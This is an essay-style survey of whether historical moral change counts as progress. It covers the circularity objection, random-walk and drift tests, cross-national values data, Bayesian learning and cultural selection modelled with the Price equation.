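# Can human history be trusted to improve our values? How moral change happens, and how to tell good change from accident

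## What it means for moral change to be good, accidental or reliable

Moral progress is the idea that a society's moral beliefs, practices and institutions can change for the better. Many Enlightenment writers took it for granted. Hegel thought that history had a goal, human freedom, and had reached it in the Prussia of his own day. Kant, on one reading, thought progress possible but not guaranteed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, world wars and colonial conquest made such optimism look naive in the twentieth century, and the philosophers who have recently revived the subject defend a much more modest claim, that progress is possible, local, open-ended and liable to reversal. Two hundred years ago, slavery was legal in much of the world, families in China bound their daughters' feet, and women could not vote. These are the kinds of cases the philosophers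 argue over, and most people today think we are better off for having changed our minds about them.

We judge moral change by values that the same history gave us. If "better" means "closer to what we now believe", any change that led to our current values counts as improvement, whatever those values are. A society that had come to accept slavery over the past two centuries would also see that change as progress.

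### The circularity problem

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Is Morality Preference?* (2008), Subhan holds that there is no morality apart from what people want. Obert disagrees, and offers the last three thousand years as evidence, citing free speech, democracy, street protests against wars and the end of slavery. Subhan replies that someone who wanders at random and then measures each earlier position against the final one will see "continuous 'advancement'" towards wherever they happened to stop. Holden Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, reports the same objection from his readers, who told him that calling the acceptance of homosexuality progress just means judging the past by today's standards.

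A small calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose approval of some practice is measured from 0 to 100 and moves two points up or down each decade on the toss of a fair coin. This is a random walk, a series in which each step is random and independent of the earlier ones. The gap between today's value and the value n decades ago is the sum of the n steps in between. Squaring that sum gives the square of each step, plus the products of each step with every other. The products average zero, because each step is as likely to go up as down whatever the others did. So for steps of size s, the expected squared gap is n times s squared, which here is 4n.

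| Years before today | Steps (n) | Expected squared gap | Typical gap in points (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 20 |
| 640 | 64 | 256 | 16 |
| 360 | 36 | 144 | 12 |
| 160 | 16 | 64 | 8 |
| 40 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing improved in this history, but the gap closes steadily. It even seems to close faster nearer the present, since the first four points take 360 years and the last four take 40. A single value would move irregularly and might cross today's level several times before ending there. But with a hundred independent values, the average squared gap at any date typically differs from the expected figure by only about 14 per cent, so the curve looks smooth.

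The arithmetic is the same from any other date. Someone in 1500 would see values move closer to those of 1500 over the earlier centuries and, if shown the later centuries, would see them move away at the same rate. Every generation would see moral improvement up to its own time and decline afterwards.

This doesn't show that values moved at random. If we add a steady push of m points per decade to the random steps, the expected squared gap becomes n times s squared plus n squared times m squared, which also shrinks to zero at the present. Because a closing gap fits both histories, we can't use it to distinguish them, though statistical tests that use the path itself, rather than the distance from its end, can do better.

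Our approval of our own values is weak evidence that a good process formed them, for much the same reason. Suppose people would approve of the values they grew up with 95 per cent of the time if a good process had formed those values, and 90 per cent of the time if a bad one had. These numbers are invented, but the second can't be much lower, given how contentedly past societies lived with their own customs. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that the process was good should become about 51 per cent confident after noticing this approval.

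Judging the past by present beliefs doesn't by itself show that change was random. Physicists also judge old physics by the physics they now believe, and nobody concludes that the change from Aristotle to Newton was random. But physicists can also show that newer theories better predict eclipses and the flight of cannonballs, which a follower of Aristotle could have checked. A reader commenting under *Is Morality Preference?* asked what free speech and democracy increase, given that scientific change has made models more accurate. Someone answered "justice", and the first reader objected that everyone favours justice but means something different by it. Avoiding this circularity requires a standard of "better" that doesn't refer to what people now believe, and some way of checking whether a change meets it.

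### Change, progress and truth

Moral change is a lasting shift in what a society approves, condemns or requires, whether for better or worse. A country that gives up duelling undergoes moral change, and so does one that takes up burning heretics. The philosopher Federico Bina distinguishes theories of moral change, which describe and explain, from claims of moral progress, which are evaluative. Moral progress is moral change for the better, by a standard that the speaker has to state.

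Philosophers disagree about whether improvements that happen by luck count as moral progress. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, require a causal link between the earlier state and the later one. They think an architect who changes a design at random and happens to improve it has not made progress in designing the house. In their survey *Moral progress*, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) describe a narrow view on which an improvement counts only if people's moral capacities helped to bring it about. On this view, a tyrant's death from cancer is not moral progress, however many lives it saves. On the broad view, any morally desirable change counts. The broad usage has the practical advantage that we can call a change good and then ask separately whether it was accidental.

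An older dispute between moral realism and antirealism lies behind these definitions. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so that slavery was wrong in Athens even if no Athenian thought so. Antirealists deny this, but they disagree about what morality is instead. Some think moral judgements express preferences, some think moral claims are meant to state facts but are all false, and some think people make moral standards but can make them well or badly. Karnofsky calls himself a "quasi-realist". He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think of his choices after learning and reflecting more, much as someone can regard taste in art as subjective and still want to improve their own.

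Realism doesn't solve the circularity problem. Even if there are facts for moral beliefs to be right about, realism gives us no way to detect them, and a society that had fallen into error would feel as sure of itself as one that had found the truth. Musschenga and Meynen say the realism debate offers no usable test of progress because it concerns how to explain progress, not how to detect it. Antirealism doesn't remove the question of how to detect progress either, except for someone who thinks every standard is as good as every other. Subhan concedes that if the arguments that persuade people consistently favor one direction, it would make sense to speak of moral change as having a direction, even if no morality exists outside human minds.

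### Four standards for calling a change good

*Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, separates the question of what would make a change count as progress from the question of whether any actual change qualifies. Four answers to the first question recur in the literature, and each requires a different kind of evidence to answer the second.

If there are moral truths independent of opinion, a change is good when it brings belief and conduct nearer to them. The utilitarian Peter Singer thinks reasoning can bring this about, since people who set aside group loyalty and think consistently arrive at equal consideration for everyone's interests. Thomas Nagel, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, holds that the reasons against slavery could always have been recognised, but that nobody living under feudalism could have reasoned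 their way to the principles behind religious freedom, which had to grow out of later experience. Using truth as a standard requires evidence that the causes of a change were connected to the truth, so that the match between the change and the truth is not a coincidence. Such evidence is hard to find, although Michael Huemer argues that the liberal turn of recent centuries provides it. Sauer and colleagues also mention that if progress is real, earlier people were deeply wrong without knowing it, and we may be too.

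The standard of endorsement after reflection assumes less about reality. Under it, a change is good if people would approve of it once they had learned more and thought longer. Karnofsky applies this to a single person. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has a version for groups, in which a rule is justified if everyone affected by it would accept it after an ideal conversation, held with full information and mutual sympathy. No such conversation has ever taken place, so the evidence has to be indirect. We can look at what people conclude as they learn the facts and hear from those affected, and at whether people who start with very different views come to agree. But it is hard to say what counts as reflection. A person ten years from now may have read widely or absorbed propaganda, and will feel wiser either way. If "reflection" just means whatever a culture does to opinion over a century, the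 standard is circular again. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) uses Kitcher's theory as the test case for a bolder idea, that following a good method of moral inquiry might itself be progress, as well as lead to it. We would then not have to judge outcomes at all, which seems too generous because a fair discussion can still end in a bad rule.

Welfare is the standard with the best data. By this standard, a change is good when the lives of people and animals go better. Ruiz de Lira (2024), in *Moral Progress*, notes that average income has risen from about $3 to about $30 a day over 250 years, with large gains in literacy and education. He calls this social progress and reserves "moral progress" for better beliefs, intentions and behaviour. One can happen without the other. Killings in Europe have fallen sharply since about 1450, but Sauer and colleagues report one explanation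 in which states got better at keeping the peace, rather than people becoming less inclined to murder.

This standard relies on measures of health, safety, suffering and freedom, which can be collected without consulting today's moral opinions. Some of these things mattered to people in the past too, since parents in 1600 also wanted their children to survive. But someone still has to decide what counts as welfare, whose welfare counts and how to add it up. Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, which includes bodily health, practical reason and play, is one attempt to do this without reducing welfare to income or happiness. The choice of weights matters especially for animals. Ruiz de Lira includes the growing number of factory-farmed animals among the caveats to an optimistic picture, but a reader who gives their suffering enough weight may conclude that it outweighs the gains.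 Ranking welfare above honour or piety is also a moral judgement, and a warrior aristocrat would have disputed it.

Kitcher's main proposal judges moral change by what morality is for. Early humans lived in small bands that depended on cooperation, which broke down when members ignored one another's interests. Kitcher calls these breakdowns "altruism failures". Rules repaired some of them, because a person who didn't feel like sharing could still obey a command to share. On this account, a change is good when it deals better with the problems that morality arose to solve, and progress means reducing those problems, with no final goal. Anthropology and history would supply the evidence by showing what moral codes did for the groups that had them, and whether a new rule reduced the conflict it addressed without starting a worse one. Musschenga and Meynen see the appeal of a standard that seems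 to need no moral premise. But a caste system that everyone has learned to accept may keep the peace very well. Kitcher can rule it out by requiring that moral deliberation respond to the desires of all human beings, but then the standard is no longer morally neutral.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell reject the functional account and other accounts that reduce moral progress to one thing. They argue that there are several types of progress, none reducible to the others, and think that people who know how fallible they are should be wary of deciding in advance what counts as progress.

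Measuring moral progress by simply counting something gives odd results without a standard for what makes a change good. One could count the beings whose interests a society takes into account, which fits Singer's image of an expanding circle of moral concern. Musschenga and Meynen cite Stan Godlovitch's proposal that morality also advances when it covers more of life and leaves less conduct plainly permissible. By that measure, the acceptance of homosexuality and of sex outside marriage was a step backwards, but Sauer and colleagues list both among the cases where progress consists in dropping a prohibition that should never have existed.

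Ruiz de Lira suggests relying on agreement among moral theories. If the plausible versions of the main theories all condemn a practice, as they do slavery, one can be confident that it is wrong without knowing which theory is right. This is sensible advice for a legislator, but the agreement is weaker evidence about history than it looks, because the philosophers who refined those theories mostly grew up after abolition and would probably have rejected any theory that permitted slavery. Dale Jamieson measures progress by a list of accepted cases, such as the abolition of war and slavery and respect for animals, and concedes that the list may reflect the liberal culture he belongs to.

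### Direction, cause and goodness

"Has morality improved?" combines three questions: whether values moved in a direction, what moved them, and whether that cause has anything to do with goodness, by whichever standard is in use. The answers can come in almost any combination. Values might move steadily for centuries towards something terrible, or they might improve through a series of unrelated events, with no trend anyone could have projected forward.

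A society whose moral opinions move like a random walk may still be learning. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Testing Moral Progress* that when a rational person learns about some quantity from a stream of information, their estimate of it should move like a random walk. If they could foresee that the estimate would rise next year, they would already have reason to raise it now. Many people would take a steady trend in moral opinion as a sign that a society is learning, but on Hanson's argument it is a reason to suspect that something other than learning is causing the change. Real societies are not ideal learners, though, and slow learning could well produce a trend, so the shape of the path can't settle whether the changes were for the better.

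Bina requires four things of any theory of moral progress: a standard, a theory of value that justifies that standard, tools for measuring whether a change meets it, and a factual account of how moral change happens. The factual account distinguishes a good change from a lucky one by identifying its cause.

A process is reliable if it would tend to produce good values from many starting points, not only the one it had. Suppose a small country habitually copies the customs of its richest neighbour. The neighbour gives up judicial torture, and the small country follows. The change is good, but it gives people no reason to trust the habit, because the same habit would have brought in slave markets if the richest neighbour had been a slave-trading power.

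Reliability comes in degrees and depends on circumstances. If rich countries usually had humane laws, copying the richest country's laws would work fairly well until a cruel country became the richest. A process can therefore produce good results for a long time and then fail, particularly if it responds to something that has only coincided with goodness so far. Nobody can rerun history from other starting points to test whether a process is reliable. The nearest substitutes are comparing societies that had different starting points but experienced the same cause of moral change, and examining closely what that cause responds to.

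## Whether values have moved in one direction

Michael Huemer is sure that values have moved in one direction. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Testing Moral Progress*, Huemer finds that opinion on war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, segregation, torture, execution and colonisation has moved in a liberal direction for centuries, in nearly every country. He concludes, "This is not a random walk." The gap between past and present values would also close over time if values followed a random walk, so checking his claim means looking at the path that values took rather than at how far past societies' values were from ours.

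### Schwitzgebel's test

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, outlines a test that doesn't require deciding first which values are right. He imagines 26 values, labelled A to Z, and gives each society a score between -1 and +1 on each value. One society might score +0.8 on racial equality, while another that thinks people ought to favour their own race might score -0.3.

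If values follow a random walk, societies should not tend to stay at any particular score. Trends should be temporary, rising in some societies and falling in others. The rival view, which Schwitzgebel calls the Arc of History Theory, is that each value has a best score and that societies approach it slowly, with setbacks. If the best score for A is +0.8, societies near +0.8 should stay there or soon return, and a society at -0.6 should climb over the centuries. To test these views, researchers would score many societies over many centuries and look for scores that societies move toward and stay near. Schwitzgebel admits this would be difficult to do well.

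In an earlier version, *Has Civilization Made Moral Progress?* (2012), he simulated both patterns. Each issue moved at random by up to 0.3 per period, and in the progress version he added a steady push of 0.1. He expected the pushed series to reach their extremes at the beginning and end, and the random series to reach them anywhere. But random series also tend to reach their extremes near the ends. By the arcsine law of probability, a long random walk with no limits on its range has about a 41 per cent chance of reaching its highest point in the first or last tenth of the period, but only about a 13 per cent chance of reaching it in the middle fifth, an equal length of time. So if support for slavery was highest at the start of the record, that is weaker evidence of a push than it looks.

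Whether values show a trend also depends on the period chosen. Schwitzgebel guesses that opinion since the 1600s would look like a trend and that opinion since antiquity would look much more random. One argument for using the shorter period is that reasoning could shift opinion widely only after printing had spread philosophical ideas. But industrialisation happened in the same period, and it may have pushed values in one direction whether or not there were good reasons for the change.

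An anonymous reader of the 2025 post objected that a random walk with momentum would look like an arc. In such a walk, a value is equally likely to start by rising or falling, but then tends to keep going the same way. Suppose a value moves up or down each decade and has a 90 per cent chance of repeating its last move. Runs in one direction then last a century on average, and about 5 per cent last three centuries or more. If that chance were 50 per cent, about one run in 500 million would last that long. Moral opinion plausibly has momentum, since people join a cause more readily when it is winning.

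Schwitzgebel's answer is to compare cultures. Different societies should move in different directions if the change is momentum that began by chance, and in the same direction if history has an arc. I think this approach is right in principle, but it requires societies that change independently, and countries copy one another. A movement that began by accident in one rich country could look like a worldwide trend.

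Values could move steadily in one direction without improving. Schwitzgebel credits François Kammerer with this point and gives the example of "Capitalist Dominance", a theory on which values move steadily for reasons unconnected with justice. A reader of the 2012 post had similarly objected that two centuries of growing repression of women would produce a lasting trend. Schwitzgebel had already conceded that a trend is at best evidence that one necessary condition of progress holds.

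### Telling a push from chance

Geneticists have a similar problem when one variant of a gene becomes more common. The variant may have an advantage, in which case they speak of selection, or its rise may be drift, which is change that comes from chance in copying. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, devised the frequency increment test to distinguish the two. It takes a variant's share of the population at several dates and rescales each change:

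Y = (v₂ − v₁) / √(2 × v₁ × (1 − v₁) × (t₂ − t₁))

Here v₁ and v₂ are the shares at two successive dates, t₁ and t₂. The division adjusts for the fact that chance alone moves a share further over a longer interval, and further when the share is near a half than when nearly everyone or nearly no one has the variant. Under drift, the rescaled changes should scatter around zero with roughly equal spread. The test uses the t statistic, which is the average rescaled change divided by its standard error, to check whether that average is too far from zero to be explained by drift.

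Suppose approval of some practice rises from 20 to 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent at ten-year intervals.

| Change | 2 × v₁ × (1 − v₁) × 10 | Square root | Rescaled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 3.2 | 1.789 | 0.0559 |
| 30% to 40% | 4.2 | 2.049 | 0.0488 |
| 40% to 50% | 4.8 | 2.191 | 0.0456 |
| 50% to 60% | 5.0 | 2.236 | 0.0447 |

The four changes average 0.0488, with a standard deviation of 0.0051. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of four gives a standard error of about 0.0025, so t is about 19. Four changes give three degrees of freedom, so a t above 3.18 is enough to reject drift at the usual 5 per cent level. Drift would produce a value as extreme as 19 about three times in 10,000.

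The result depends on how steady the rise is. If approval had gone from 20 to 45, 30, 65 and then 60 per cent, the total rise would have been the same, but t would be only about 0.9 and we couldn't reject drift.

Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, applied the test to 36 English verbs with competing past tenses, using American texts from 1810 to 2009. They could reject drift for only six. They also showed that pure drift can produce the smooth S-shaped curve that linguists had often accepted as a sign of selection, when the texts are grouped into broad date bands. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis with different date bands. They rejected drift for roughly the same number of verbs, but which verbs these were often depended on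 the bands. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) drops the assumption that the rescaled changes follow a normal distribution, and its results broadly agree with those of other methods.

The test would be poorly suited to a series of five opinion polls. Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues warn in *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks* (2020) that false positives become more common when there are few time points, and that cultural data often violate the normality assumption. The test can also miss real selection. Feder and colleagues tried it on three yeast mutations that were probably all beneficial, and it detected selection in two.

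Rejecting drift doesn't show what caused a change. In four of the six verbs the irregular form was becoming more common, as when "snuck" replaced "sneaked", and nobody would call that an improvement in English. Karjus and colleagues list several things that can favour a word, including the prestige of the people who use it, the effort it takes to say and the rulings of language authorities. A moral opinion could spread for equally varied reasons. The test also doesn't answer the momentum objection, because it assumes that each change is independent of the one before. *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language* (2018) describes a simulation in which words gain popularity merely because they have been gaining it, which also produces an S-shaped curve.

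### Seventy-six countries since 1981

The best data for comparing societies cover only forty years. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used the World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world in seven waves since 1981. They analyzed answers to the 40 questions about values that appeared in every wave, from the 76 countries with more than one wave (about 406,000 respondents). They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how widely the averages were spread in each wave to see whether countries were moving apart.

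Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 values. The spread of opinion on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141 per cent between the first wave and the last. It grew by 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children. For example, between each country's first survey and its latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

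The countries taking part changed from wave to wave, which alone could have widened the spread. Jackson and Medvedev checked for this in several ways and still found divergence among the 18 countries that took part in at least five waves. For the seven values that diverged most, the spread grew through the fifth wave and then levelled off.

These results challenge Huemer's argument that societies should converge if people have some access to moral truth. Hanson had already described the pattern as "change, not convergence". But divergence doesn't rule out a common direction. If every country were moving from 0.2 to 0.8 on some value, the spread would be widest when half had arrived and the rest had not yet started, and it would disappear once the rest caught up. The later plateau could be the midpoint of such a process or the start of a lasting division, and forty years is too short to tell.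 On the seven most divergent values, averages for Europe, the Americas and Oceania moved towards individual choice while those for Asia and Africa barely changed, which looks more like a regional trend than a worldwide one.

Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values, and income was the strongest correlate of similarity. Geography also became more important over time, as neighbouring countries' values grew more alike while values across the world as a whole diverged.

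Another of the study's results weakens Huemer's argument from the number of issues that moved together. Two underlying dimensions accounted for about 81 per cent of the variation between countries on all 40 values. If ten issues moved independently and at random, the chance that all ten would go the same way would be one in 512. If the ten issues reflected only two independent dimensions, the chance would be one in two. Huemer's list of nine may therefore contain far fewer than nine separate pieces of evidence, and Schwitzgebel's 26 values may contain far fewer than 26.

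### Values missing from the list

Any such test also depends on which values go on the list. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern argues that people who see an expanding circle of moral concern have left out the cases where it shrank. The gods were once close to the centre of moral life. Greek cities consulted oracles on matters of state, and people respected the gods' property and feared offending them. The dead have lost standing too. Families used to tend graves and make offerings to their ancestors, and the wealthy could endow perpetual prayers for their souls. Modern courts are sceptical of perpetual bequests, and Europeans dug up Egyptian mummies by the thousand and used them for fuel, medicine and paint.

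The obvious reply is that the gods don't exist, so we corrected a factual mistake and no one lost anything. Gwern takes up C. S. Lewis's point that people who stopped burning witches because they stopped believing in them had learned something but hadn't become more humane. Gwern complains that people use this reply selectively, counting every inclusion as moral progress and every exclusion as a correction of fact. I find the complaint stronger for the dead than for gods, since everyone agrees that our great-grandparents existed and had wishes about their graves. It is stronger still for prisoners. Gwern quotes a writer who says that at least 50,000 men in the United States wake up in solitary confinement on any given day, and no change in factual belief makes that easier to excuse.

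Gwern's cases bear on Schwitzgebel's test in different ways. A long decline in respect for the dead counts against a growing circle, but it is still a trend in one direction. Judicial torture is a better counterexample to direction. In parts of northern Europe it was rare before Roman rule, common under it, rare again afterwards, and common once more when centralising states revived Roman law. Those states later gave it up. China went through even more cycles. The treatment of newborn and unborn children has also varied. Early Rome required fathers to kill deformed infants, while the later empire banned infanticide to little effect. Early Christians condemned infanticide but seem to have tolerated abortion, which the Catholic Church now treats as murder and many countries allow.

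Acceptance of same-sex relationships, one of the values that had moved fastest, has recently declined in the United States. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022, then fell to 65 per cent by May 2026. The share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 to 62 per cent between 2022 and 2026. Most of the change was among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage dropped from 55 to 37 per cent, while support among Democrats stayed at 87 per cent.

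The fall extends beyond the United States. Across 23 countries that Ipsos (2026) has polled since 2021, average support for laws against anti-LGBT discrimination fell from 57 per cent in 2021 to 51 in 2025, then was 52 in 2026. Support for letting transgender athletes compete according to their gender identity fell from 32 to 22 per cent over the five years. Ipsos describes attitudes as stabilising, though its summary of the survey also reports that support for same-sex marriage or other legal recognition has fallen three points since 2025.

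A six-point fall after a 44-point rise is small, and the arc theory allows for setbacks. It predicts that opinion will recover, which will take years to check. The American fall is concentrated in one party, which suggests a political cause more than random movement across the population. These polls all concern attitudes to LGBT people, so they are little evidence of whether support for democracy, say, or opposition to torture is also slipping.

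### Would moral learning leave a trend?

Suppose Huemer is right about the trend after all. Hanson argued that a steady trend would count against moral learning, because a rational learner's estimates should move like a random walk. The requirement is weaker than that. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that rational beliefs form a martingale, meaning the expected next belief equals the present one.

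This limits the average change in confidence, but not how often confidence rises or falls. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of a claim might have an 80 per cent chance of rising to 85 and a 20 per cent chance of falling to 60. The average is still 80. A rational person's confidence can therefore rise slightly most of the time, provided the occasional falls are large enough to balance the rises.

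Hanson's argument has a more important gap. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 50 per cent likely and is about to receive a signal that is right 60 per cent of the time. A favourable signal will raise their belief to 0.6, and an unfavourable one will lower it to 0.4. They regard the two as equally likely, so their expected next belief is 0.5. But if the claim is true, the favourable signal has a 60 per cent chance of arriving, and the expected belief is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. If the claim is false, the expected belief is 0.48. After ten such independent signals, the expected belief in a true claim is about 0.65.

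Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, show that a Bayesian learner's expected belief in whatever is true never falls below their starting belief. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove the stronger result that someone who knows the truth considers it more likely than the learner does that the learner will become highly confident in it. So a society that was learning moral truths would tend to move towards them. An observer who already knew those truths could have forecast the movement, but the people learning them could not. When we look back, we are in that observer's position only if our own values are correct, which is the point in dispute.

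Hanson's argument still applies to forecasts. If people in 1900 had expected opinion to keep becoming more liberal, and had thought this was because people were learning, they should have adopted the later opinions at once. Gwern raises the same puzzle about people who recommend vegetarianism by arguing that posterity will condemn eating meat. If we can foresee moral improvements, why haven't we already adopted them? Gwern suggests that most people may be too set in their ways to do so.

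Polls add a complication because they measure how many people hold a view rather than how one person's confidence changes. Suppose a new argument persuades everyone who hears it and reaches another 2 per cent of the population each year. Approval would rise steadily for fifty years, even though nobody could have predicted their own change of mind.

A trend is therefore compatible with moral learning, but Hanson draws two other predictions from the idea that values change through learning. The first is that opinion should change faster when people are getting more relevant information. The spread of printing and schooling could explain why change has sped up in recent centuries. The second is that opinion should not differ much between countries, because people who know roughly what the rest of the world believes should learn much more from that than from their own experience. Learning might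 therefore explain the world's average opinion, but large differences between countries are harder to reconcile with it. Jackson and Medvedev report that between about 2000 and 2020, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Hanson thinks rising wealth explains changes in values better than learning does, but income per person in both places doubled from about $25,000 to about $50,000 over those years, so wealth alone doesn't explain the widening gap either.

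## Cultural selection and drift

Learning and wealth don't easily explain why acceptance of homosexuality grew much faster in Canada than in Hong Kong, so it helps to look at how customs spread in general. Cultural selection is the spread of some customs over others because of what they do for the people or societies that hold them. People keep some customs and drop others, and societies with certain customs last while their neighbours break up or lose their land. This can push values in one direction for centuries without anyone intending it. Sometimes the result is an improvement, as when a better spear replaces a worse one. Whether selection improves morality depends on which effects help a moral custom spread.

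### Customs that seem to work

Singh, in *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*, argues that people shape culture mainly by keeping whatever they think serves their goals. Someone who wants to cure a child's fever tries a remedy, judges whether it worked, and keeps or changes it. Others copy the remedies that look most effective, and after many generations the custom may be elaborate and very convincing. Singh calls this selection "subjective" because both the goals and the judgements of whether a custom meets them come from human psychology.

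Those judgements are fairly good for spears but poor for anything with delayed or irregular results. People who wash their hands still fall ill sometimes, and people who don't often stay well, so many societies never took up handwashing. Rain rituals catch on more easily because it always rains eventually, which makes them seem to work. In Song dynasty China, people used lizards to try to bring rain because lizards look like dragons, which Chinese tradition linked with rain.

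Moral beliefs can spread in the same way. A belief in witches explains why a cow died and gives people something to accuse a rival of. Both uses help the belief spread, even if the accused did nothing. Similarly, people who distrust their neighbours have a reason to promote the belief that gods punish cheats if they think it will keep the neighbours honest. Researchers still disagree about whether it does.

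Even a custom that works may not do what an outsider would want. In northern Somalia, groups of up to several thousand people paid blood money together after one of them killed someone. The payment settled the quarrel between the two lineages, but each person's share could be so small that it hardly discouraged the next killing. People who wanted to avoid a feud had good reason to keep the custom, though someone who wanted fewer killings might have looked for a different custom.

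Singh published a longer version of the theory in 2026, along with 27 commentaries, and several commentators wanted to know more about the role of power. A custom that enriches landlords and ruins their tenants can last for centuries if the landlords decide which customs stay. The theory allows for this, since Singh accepts that institutions depend on the relative power of the people involved. But then we learn little from the claim that people keep what serves their goals unless we know which people. Other commentators objected that social norms shape people's goals. A mother who grew up thinking obedience was a girl's most important virtue will judge customs by whether they produce obedient daughters, so her satisfaction with them is weak evidence that they are good.

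One of the commentaries treats moral progress as an exception to the theory. It argues that societies acted on principle, rather than for their own narrow advantage, when they extended moral status to more people and gave up cruel punishments. It attributes these changes to empathy, the ability to override a first reaction after reflection, and institutions that support both.

Singh's theory could explain these cases by counting sympathy for strangers as a goal. Someone who can't bear to watch a flogging will favour a law against it. But we can always find some goal, after the event, that a custom happened to serve. To guard against this, Singh names the goal first and derives predictions from it, for example that people will rely less on a custom if they get something that serves the goal better. For flogging, we might check whether people who mainly wanted less crime gave it up once they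 believed that prison deterred criminals equally well. If they did, subjective selection would explain part of the reform without appealing to moral progress. If people gave up flogging while still believing that it worked best, the commentary's case would be stronger.

### Customs that help societies last

American prison gangs show how individual choices can lead to competition between groups. Before the 1950s, inmates gathered in loose cliques and could belong to several at once. In 1957, young Mexican Americans in a California prison formed a gang with exclusive, lifelong membership to defend themselves against other inmates. The gang came to dominate the prison, and its members cooperated very well with each other, partly to rob inmates who had no gang. Others then formed gangs on the same model, which spread through the state's prisons. The founders wanted safety, and the rules they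 chose happened to make their group stronger than its rivals.

Whole societies compete too. They can win by conquering their neighbours or, according to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, by attracting migrants, growing faster or having enough prestige that others imitate them. Biologists call this process group selection. Richerson and colleagues (2016) argue that it has shaped human cooperation, and doubt that any rival theory can fully explain how shared rules hold large societies together.

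The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, separates selection from other causes of change. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, explains how to apply it to culture. For a custom that each society either has or lacks, we can write it as:

w̄ × Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is 1 for a society with the custom and 0 for a society without it, so its average, z̄, is the share of societies that have the custom. Fitness, w, is the number of successors a society leaves in the next generation, and w̄ is the average fitness. The covariance term is the part of the change due to selection, and cov(w, z) is positive if societies with the custom leave more successors than the rest. The last term, where E is an average over all the societies, covers any change between a society and its successors, such as people abandoning the custom.

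Suppose half of all societies have some custom and survive 10 per cent more often than the others. If their fitness is 1.1 and the others' is 1, the average is 1.05. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 0.55 − 1.05 × 0.5, which is 0.025. If no society adopts or drops the custom, the last term is zero. Dividing 0.025 by 1.05 gives 0.024, so the share with the custom rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent in one generation.

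If 5 per cent of the surviving societies with the custom abandon it, the last term becomes 0.5 × 1.1 × (−0.05), or −0.0275, which slightly outweighs the 0.025 from selection. The share falls to 49.8 per cent, even though societies with the custom still survive more often. If both rates stayed the same, the share would settle at 45 per cent. If more than about 9 per cent abandoned the custom each generation, it would eventually disappear.

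The last term matters more for customs than for genes. Cells copy DNA the same way whatever it codes for, so in genetics the term is usually close to zero and a steady trend points to selection. But people forget, simplify, embellish and disagree. Nettle shows the effect by simulating 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers in the previous generation. In the first version, learners prefer teachers with simple songs and copy them accurately. In the second, they pick teachers at random but fill gaps in their memory with something more predictable. In the third, they admire and seek out singers with complicated songs, but forget so much that their own versions come out simpler. Songs become simpler at almost the same rate in all three versions, even though selection favours complicated songs in the third.

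A religion could soften in the same way. Its strictest preachers might attract the most disciples, while each generation remembers the rules a little more loosely. A historian who saw only the softening might conclude that leniency had some advantage, even though selection had favoured strictness.

*Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies the equation to the rules of online communities and treats the last term as random change. That is risky for moral beliefs, because the last term includes changes that happen when an argument persuades people to give up a custom, as well as changes due to forgetfulness. We can use the equation to work out how much of a trend selection accounts for, but not whether the rest came from good reasons. Lewens, in *Cultural selection*, argues that we don't need selection to explain how customs become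 well adapted to their uses.

### Survival and goodness

The Price equation has no term for whether a custom is good. A 10 per cent survival advantage would raise a custom's share from 50 to 52.4 per cent whether z stood for caring for widows or killing them. The two practices would have to help societies survive in different ways. Charity might keep more people alive through a famine, while cruelty might make a society more frightening to its enemies. *What is it Like to Evolve?* quotes Darwin, who wrote in 1871 that strange customs "in complete opposition to the true welfare and happiness of mankind" had become all-powerful.

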